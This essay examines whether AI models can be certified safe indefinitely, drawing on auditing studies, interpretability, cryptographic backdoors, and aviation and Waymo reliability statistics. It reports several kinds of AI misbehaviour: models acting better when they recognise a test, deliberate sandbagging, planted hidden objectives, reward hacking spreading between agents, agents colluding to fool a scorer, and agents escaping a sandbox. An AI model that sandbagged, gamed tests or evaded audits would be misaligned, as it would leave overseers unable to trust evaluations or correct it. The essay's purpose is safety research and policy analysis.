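OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, but it could measure only what the retrained model did on the tests. If a model holds back its ability, or behaves well because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't help, because they all measure how it acts when it can tell it is being tested.

At least one model already seems to behave better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. If a regulator allowed shortcuts in up to 10 percent of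 runs, Fable 5.2 would pass the labelled test and fail the unlabelled one. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

The hospital model may also have deliberately underperformed in its 100 failed runs. If auditors examine it and find nothing, there may be nothing to find, or they may have missed something.

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss things by planting a secret in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know the secret. Airports test security staff similarly, by sending dummy weapons through the scanners. These tests show how well the auditors and their tools perform, which a regulator needs to know before deciding how much to trust a clean audit.

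### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers roughly as people would, and then train the main model to get high scores. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used this process to plant a secret objective in a model. They first trained the model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also began to exploit others it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective.

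Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the planted objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and didn't find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and looked at the model's internals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate "features", each ideally corresponding to one concept. A month later, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some teams had productively used interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

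It is hard to know how much access to the model's internals helped, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. The data was unusually helpful here because it included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A harmful objective that arose by accident would probably leave no such description. Still, the result is a good reason to give auditors much more access than a customer has.

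### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Four teams and one secret are too few to estimate a success rate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built *AuditBench*, which replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 secret behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into four models, one for each combination of two training methods and two methods of stopping the model from confessing, for a total of 56.

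The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the secret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that starts many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
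| A helper that writes the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Tools that do were useful mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their secret from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

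One reason is that the agent can fail to use a good clue from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An autoencoder found features related to the input format of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool misled the agent, because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

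No tool was best for every secret. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. Audits uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, 8 using an autoencoder, and 14 using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that examine a model's internals helped, but having the model write the user's messages revealed the secret in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the users it invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

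Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the secret in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. At the lower rate, ten independent audits would all miss the secret only about 8 percent of the time, but audits with the same tools aren't independent, because they tend to miss the same things.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type best resembles a future frontier model. They suspect that secrets planted by narrow training are easier to find than problems that emerge gradually during ordinary training. But a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more. Auditing therefore has its own elicitation problem, and a secret that today's auditors miss may be easy to find in three years.

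### Models that underperform on purpose

For a capability cap, the most worrying secret is an ability that the model doesn't show. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute test of whether auditors could detect this. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing worse than they could on certain tests unless their input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had to decide which models were sandbagging.

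In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internals. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

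Prompting misled the team as well. It expected a good prompt to help sandbaggers more than honest models, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes in response to prompts that had nothing to do with the task. The strangest false alarm involved a model called Yew. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The team thought Yew was 95 percent likely to be sandbagging. It had expected a larger model to do better than the reference and became suspicious when it didn't. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence.)

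The models' internal activity was more informative. The team used probes, which are simple detectors for a particular pattern in that activity. It trained them by asking each model to play honest and dishonest characters, then checked whether the dishonest pattern appeared during the tests. The pattern appeared strongly in Cedar on many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives, and they didn't work at all on Oak, the second sandbagger. Because the team couldn't reliably tell which readings to trust, it mostly ignored the probes, even though no other method had detected Cedar's sandbagging.

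In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores jumped by about as much as it had been holding back, and the team identified it. The team also cleared one honest model but stopped suspecting Oak, so it judged two of the five models correctly.

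Oak sandbagged only on hacking puzzles, and the blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on them. Taylor and colleagues did this training after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The hidden trigger raised it by only 13 points, so the training had done more than undo the deliberate underperformance. Training also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, which the blue team mistook for a sign of sandbagging.

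A regulator enforcing a capability cap has an easier job than the blue team because it doesn't need to know why a score rose. If a copy of the hospital model breaks in after training on one worked example, the original is too capable, whether it was sandbagging or just needed better prompts. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, training away any sandbagging without first trying to prove it exists. Their result also supports Clymer and colleagues' proposal to fine-tune a copy on human demonstrations before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

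The method depends on having a demonstration of the right task, though. Neither training Oak on other kinds of question nor training it to stop refusing requests improved its hacking. Before Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK, nobody could have given it a worked example of that attack. An indefinite certificate has to cover abilities that testers haven't thought of, and they have no demonstrations of those.

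Planted sandbagging may also be easier to remove than real sandbagging. A model that underperformed strategically might do well whenever it recognised that it was being trained, but continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from ten models, two games and a single blue team. That sample is also too small to estimate how often the training method would fail.

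### How developers have used internals before a release

Developers can look inside a real model for signs that it recognises its tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity linked to noticing that a scenario was artificial. It then suppressed those patterns and repeated some of its tests. The model behaved worse in some cases, but in many respects still better than earlier models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that steering, a simple technique that adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracts it, worked better than more complex methods.

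This experiment comes closer than any ordinary test to showing how the model would act if it didn't suspect it was being tested, but it can't show that the suppression removed all suspicion.

According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked in 2026 for signs that Claude Mythos Preview had noticed a test without mentioning it, and studied whether suppressing those signs changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic also tested whether the model could deliberately take an action very rarely. That ability matters for a certificate because a model that has it could misbehave too rarely for the tests to catch.

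In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware that the actions were transgressive. A tester who saw only the actions might have attributed them to carelessness. Anthropic still considered the model's behaviour better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models.

Events have influenced Anthropic's confidence more than findings like these have. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because it was more uncertain after disclosing incidents involving its models' behaviour during hacking tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, kept the estimate at "low".

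The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An AI investigator with interpretability tools read transcripts of alignment tests, and an AI judge scored each one for signs that awareness of the test had affected a choice. According to the results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the judge found such signs in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, 36 percent of Opus 5.5's, 35 percent of Mythos 5.1's and 32 percent of Opus 5's.

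cheema complains that the card gives almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in which direction or by how much. This is a serious gap. If the awareness made almost no difference, the test results would still be a fair guide to how the model behaves in use. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, and in peralice's experiment on Fable, one line about testing cut cheating by a factor of five. Anthropic could investigate by suppressing the awareness and running the tests again, as it did with Sonnet 4.5.

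### What interpretability could certify

In April 2025, Amodei proposed a much larger role for interpretability, as something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also bet strongly that the field would have a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years.

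He argues that behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceptive. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking somebody whether they are a terrorist, because the answer is some evidence but not enough.

Nanda once held a similar view. In May 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor any other current method would reliably find deception in very advanced AI. Interpretability tools miss things and misdescribe some of what they find. Researchers don't know in advance what a real model contains, so they can't easily measure how much they have missed. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside the parts that people can understand, and a capable model might learn to make its internals harder to read. He still thinks the work is worth doing, especially for systems well below superintelligence.

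Amodei and Nanda disagree less about the tools than their positions suggest. Amodei's goal was to detect most problems. Nanda suggested a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of high reliability. A scan that found 90 percent of problems would meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. An indefinite certificate needs something closer to Nanda's standard, because any problem the scan misses stays in the model for as long as it is in use.

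Nanda's pessimism about fully understanding models has changed his research strategy. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". By December of that year, his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that safety needs a portfolio of methods.

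Amodei's deadline is between a few weeks and a year away, depending on how one reads "by 2027". The best tools in AuditBench found the secret in 58 percent of runs, which is hardly reliable, and those tools don't use the model's internals. Anthropic's release decisions also look more like Nanda's portfolio than Amodei's scan, because its staff use internals to check and question behavioural test results and don't treat a clean scan as enough on its own. But Amodei gave himself until at least 2030 for the full version, so it is too early to say he was wrong about that.

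### Finding a problem and proving that there is none

An auditor who finds one input that makes a model do something dangerous has proved that the model has a problem. Interpretability is already useful for this, because it can suggest where to look, and the auditor can then test the model to confirm the suspicion. But a certificate states that no input the model could receive while it stays in use will make it do something dangerous. To justify that, the auditor has to know that nothing dangerous is hidden in the places nobody looked.

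Cryptographers have shown that finding a planted secret can be impossible in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They first considered testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. If standard digital signatures are secure, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any model, and such testers will have no feasible way to find it. If guessing a trigger is as hard as guessing a 128-bit key, someone who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of finding it.

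Reading the weights might expose that kind of backdoor. But for some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain undetectable to somebody with the complete weights and training data, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Undetectable here means that for every detector anyone could feasibly run,

|P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on an honest model)| ≤ *ε*

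where *ε* is too small to matter. A detector that raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest models therefore catches only about 1 percent of backdoored ones. Any attempt to make it catch more would produce just as many extra false alarms.

The theorem concerns a developer who deliberately plants a backdoor, so it doesn't imply that accidental problems are undetectable. The AuditBench agent did find many planted problems, and the second result doesn't cover large language models. But the theorem rules out a general method for certifying networks from any source as clean. A regulator would also need evidence about where the weights came from, such as training records and proof that nobody tampered with the random choices during training.

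Positive guarantees exist only for very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Four numbers from 0 to 63 make about 17 million possible lists, few enough for a computer to check them all. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the network works. They compared 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 trained models and found that a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

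It is impossible to check every input to a language model, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible versions. A proof therefore has to rely on understanding how the model works, and Gross and colleagues had difficulty with this even on their toy task. Each part of the network makes small errors with no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst case for each error. These allowances add up, and a large model has far more parts.

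A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "picks the largest number." "Cannot help anyone break into a hospital" is hard to state that exactly, because it depends on the hospital's software and on what people do with the model's answers. A scaffold could combine a hundred harmless answers into an attack. Still, a proof about the weights that covered every possible input would have a great advantage over other evidence, because no later prompt could make it false.

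### How much of a model auditors would have to understand

Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. That would be about 3 percent coverage at most, though the total is a guess, so nobody can calculate the true percentage. Even 99 percent coverage of a billion concepts would leave ten million unexamined, and a backdoor could be among them.

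A better measure is how well the model works when researchers keep only the part they can describe. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Even the part they kept consisted of features that a person could inspect in principle, which is much less than having understood them.

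In theory, a developer could discard the unexplained remainder and deploy only the part that people understand. At the level of coverage reached for GPT-4, the model would lose much of the ability that made it worth keeping. The descriptions of the part that is kept would also have to be accurate, since a feature labelled "network maintenance" might do something else on unusual inputs.

To support an indefinite certificate, an audit would have to cover rare inputs as well as common ones. Researchers usually find features by running a model on large amounts of ordinary text. A feature that activates only on a secret trigger won't show up unless the text contains that trigger. Auditors would need either a way to find such features from the weights or a proof that the unexamined part of the model can't affect any dangerous output.

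A regulator could measure how often its auditors miss something by having an independent group plant secrets in copies of the model under review, mix in harmless copies with odd habits, and give them all to auditors who don't know which is which. To show with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 5 percent of such secrets, the auditors would have to find 59 out of 59, since 0.95^59 is just under 5 percent. That is far more than the 14 different behaviours in AuditBench or the two sandbaggers in the final British game. The secrets would also have to resemble the problems that real training produces, which nobody knows how to guarantee. How much a clean result should reassure the regulator would also depend on how likely a problem seemed beforehand.

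A cap would help with this work. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, and a cap would limit that growth. Researchers would have years instead of months to study a model, as with long laboratory trials. Anything they learned about the weights in the first year would still be true in the tenth, and they could repeat old audits with better tools.

In 2026, a certificate could honestly state that auditors with specified tools and a specified amount of time, who had found a given share of planted secrets, had found nothing serious in this model. It would need a date, because the next generation of tools might find something the auditors missed.

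## What aircraft software and Waymo show about clean safety records

A developer whose model has passed every audit could also argue that it should stay in use because people have relied on it for years and nothing terrible has happened. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and driverless cars have long had to work out how much such a record proves. It can prove a lot about common accidents, but much less about rare disasters.

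### An approval with no end date

Before airlines can fly a new kind of aircraft, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. In the United States, a certificate is "effective until surrendered, suspended, revoked" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets an end date (quoted by ARSA, a trade association of aircraft repair firms, 2026). The British rule, CAA's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity*, gives certificates "unlimited duration" as long as the holder keeps complying with the regulations.

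For large passenger aircraft, any single failure that would destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators worked backwards to this number. Historically there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed that a plane has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically:

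10^−6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^−9 per hour

Suppose airlines fly 5,000 planes of one type for 3,000 hours a year each. The fleet would need 67 years to reach a billion hours, so a failure that occurs at the target rate probably won't happen before the planes retire.

After approval, the manufacturer still has to report dangerous defects, keep its maintenance instructions current and design a fix when the FAA demands one. Airlines have to carry out the repairs that the FAA orders. New evidence can also reopen old approvals. The American certification rules, eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, contain a special regulation on fuel tank safety for aircraft that were already certified. The FAA adopted it in 2001, five years after a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800.

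The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017 by amending the 737's original certificate from 1967. New software could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond but let the plane keep flying, even after estimating in December that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software.

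The certificate stayed in force throughout. Passengers were protected after the second crash because everyone knew about it and regulators could ground every plane. A regulator could have similar power over a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but nobody could shut down every copy of gpt-oss, because anyone can download its weights.

### The rule of three

The FAA did not establish the one-in-a-billion rate for the 737's software by counting flights. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

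(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence bound the rule of three. The hospital model's 100 failed break-ins bound its success rate at about 3 percent, which still allows up to 30,000 successes in a million attempts.

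Engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show a rate of one failure per billion hours. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and if engineers fix the fault, they have a new program to test.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) used this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that testing can't establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and found that these need far too much testing as well.

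Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they will both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Developers who have one AI model monitor another face the same problem, especially if they trained both models on much the same data.

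Aviation engineers therefore judge software mainly by how it was developed: whether every line traces back to a requirement, who reviewed it, and how thoroughly it was tested. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

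Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

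### The chance of another clean year

The rule of three bounds a rate. A regulator issuing a certificate would rather know how likely the model is to get through the next ten years, and answering that requires some belief about the failure rate before any trials, called a prior. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* are clean too is

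∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Here is what 999 clean trials are worth:

| Further trials | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability at City University in London, pointed out in 1993 that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. After *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *m* trials will also be free of failures falls toward zero as *m* grows, however large *n* is. For 95 percent confidence in the next *m* trials, *n* has to be about 19 times *m*. If people use a system at a steady rate, certifying it for the next 30 years at that confidence would therefore require 570 years without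 a failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

### Giving some weight to "it cannot happen"

The uniform prior assumes that failure is always possible, since it gives no weight to *p* being exactly zero. But some failures really are impossible. A pocket calculator can't help anyone break into a hospital. Suppose a regulator gives a probability *q* to the claim that the model simply can't fail in a certain way, and spreads the remaining 1 − *q* uniformly as before. A model that can't fail always produces a clean record. One drawn from the uniform prior gets through *n* trials with probability ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that failure is impossible after *n* clean trials is

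*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/(*n* + 1))

This is also the confidence that the model will never fail, because any model that can fail eventually will if the number of trials is unlimited. With *q* = 0.1 and *n* = 999, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,000), or 99.1 percent. After 999 trials without a failure, a regulator who was initially 90 percent sure that the failure was possible would be almost certain that it would never happen.

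That is too optimistic because of the uniform prior. Under this prior, a model that can fail does so half the time on average, so 999 clean trials rule out nearly all such models. The dangerous case is a model that fails once in a million trials. It would pass all 999 trials 99.9 percent of the time, and if this were the only alternative, the clean record would raise *q* from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

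Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by assuming only what the assessor can defend and then finding the worst prior that fits. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and others developed the approach around 2011, and Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) applied it to software that might be free of faults. If all the assessor can defend is *q*, the worst case puts the remaining probability on a single failure rate *p*, chosen to do the most damage to the prediction. The chance of *m* more clean trials is then

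(*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*)) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*)

The results for 999 clean trials are much less generous:

| Starting probability that failure is impossible | Next 999 trials, uniform prior | Next 999 trials, worst case | All future trials, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 48% | 10% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 97.4% | 90% |

The last column equals *q* because the clean record adds nothing over an unlimited future, where a failure rate could be too small to show up in any record and still guarantee an eventual failure. The record does help over a limited period, particularly when *q* is already high. This favours certificates that expire and that regulators renew as the record grows.

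A permanent certificate therefore needs independent grounds for a high *q*. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby (2012) applied this idea to safety systems with a complicated main program and a backup simple enough that engineers might justifiably believe it was perfect. For an AI model, the grounds could come from an inability argument like the one Google DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from an audit of the model's internals. GPT-2 would get a *q* near 1 for most catastrophes, but hardly anyone could defend a value that high for an expert-level AI.

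### Waymo's 271 million miles

Clean records are more useful for failures that happen often enough to count. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Over that distance, human drivers in the same places would be expected to have about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 3. They also had about 80 crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with 437 expected for human drivers, and about 183 in which anyone was hurt, compared with 1,024.

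The cars did much better at some things than others:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
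| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

All of these figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which the car in front can't always prevent if the driver behind isn't paying attention.

Waymo published these figures about its own product, but American law requires it to report the crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Its researchers have also published the method in a journal. The most recent paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. People don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment,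 the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver.

Three serious crashes are a small sample, but the highest true average compatible with seeing three is about nine, which would still be 85 percent below the human rate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which even with no deaths would be barely enough to show that its cars are no deadlier than the American average. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

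#### New software and new cities

Waymo keeps changing its software, and its headline figures combine all versions. Suppose the newest version has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury. By the rule of three, its serious-injury rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles, worse than the human rate of 0.21. It would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury before we could conclude that it is safer than human drivers. The older miles are relevant only if the new version drives much like the old ones, and we can't determine that from the crash record.

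Waymo acknowledges this and treats the crash record as a check on its approval process. It evaluates each new version separately before release and has a safety case for the process as a whole. Its engineers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

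A frozen AI model has the advantage here, because its whole record belongs to one set of weights. Its surroundings still change, and Waymo's cities give some idea of how well a record carries over:

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
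| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |

Using Austin's record to predict the rate in Los Angeles would have given 0.52, when the actual rate was 0.86. That is a fairly good prediction for a new city, and Waymo's cars were still much safer there than human drivers. But none of these places gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little. The record is therefore little evidence of how safe the cars would be on a Minnesota freeway in January.

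For a chatbot, the equivalent of driving in a new city might be working in a new language, profession or scaffold. Some of these changes will be small, like going from Austin to Los Angeles, and others will be large, like driving in snow for the first time, and a regulator can't always tell which in advance.

### Ten billion clean conversations

Suppose a chatbot has had ten billion conversations without helping to cause a catastrophe. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3 in ten billion, so the next 100 billion conversations could still include about 30 failures. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance of no failures in those conversations is about 1 in 11.

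Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At two billion conversations a day, a popular chatbot would get through the 10 billion conversations in the clean record in five days and the next 100 billion in seven weeks. Aviation's rate of one catastrophe in a billion is low enough that a fleet would almost never have one in its lifetime, but at that rate the chatbot would average two a day.

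The estimate of 30 also depends on assumptions that fit a chatbot worse than an aircraft part.

The ten billion conversations aren't independent trials. Many are close to copies of one another, and AI agents increasingly work in groups where one can influence the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could cheat by passing an automatic check without properly doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

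If agents in such a network tend to fail together, 256,000 clean agents could count as only about 1,000 independent trials, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1 in 85,000 to 1 in 333. Agents have already failed together in this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to fool the scoring program. OpenAI agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

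The calculation also assumes that people will keep using the chatbot as they have so far. The ten billion conversations provide little evidence about what happens once a company connects the chatbot to a laboratory robot.

Adversaries are an even bigger problem. People spend weeks looking for ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, whereas pedestrians don't study a Waymo car to find a movement that makes it crash. When somebody finds a jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, includes contests to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding. If attempts were independent, someone who made 231 of them would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest,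 with 11.4 percent of attempts succeeding.

Finally, a clean record is evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed failures. Investigators can usually find a crashed plane, but they may never learn that a chatbot helped with a crime, and some harms from GPT-4o came to light only after its release. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. If people notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). If they notice one in ten, the ten billion apparently clean conversations are consistent with up to about 300 failures in the next 100 billion.

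### Forecasting failures before they happen

Testers can learn more from a clean test than that nothing went wrong. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply on one try in a million, and testers can measure how close it comes to complying. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a given bad behaviour. A few queries have a much higher probability than the rest and account for much of the risk.

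The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They take the ten highest scores in a test and fit a straight line to show how the score rises as queries become rarer. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest query in a much larger set. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries works once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The value of −ln *p* has dropped by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps dropping by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is:

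| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
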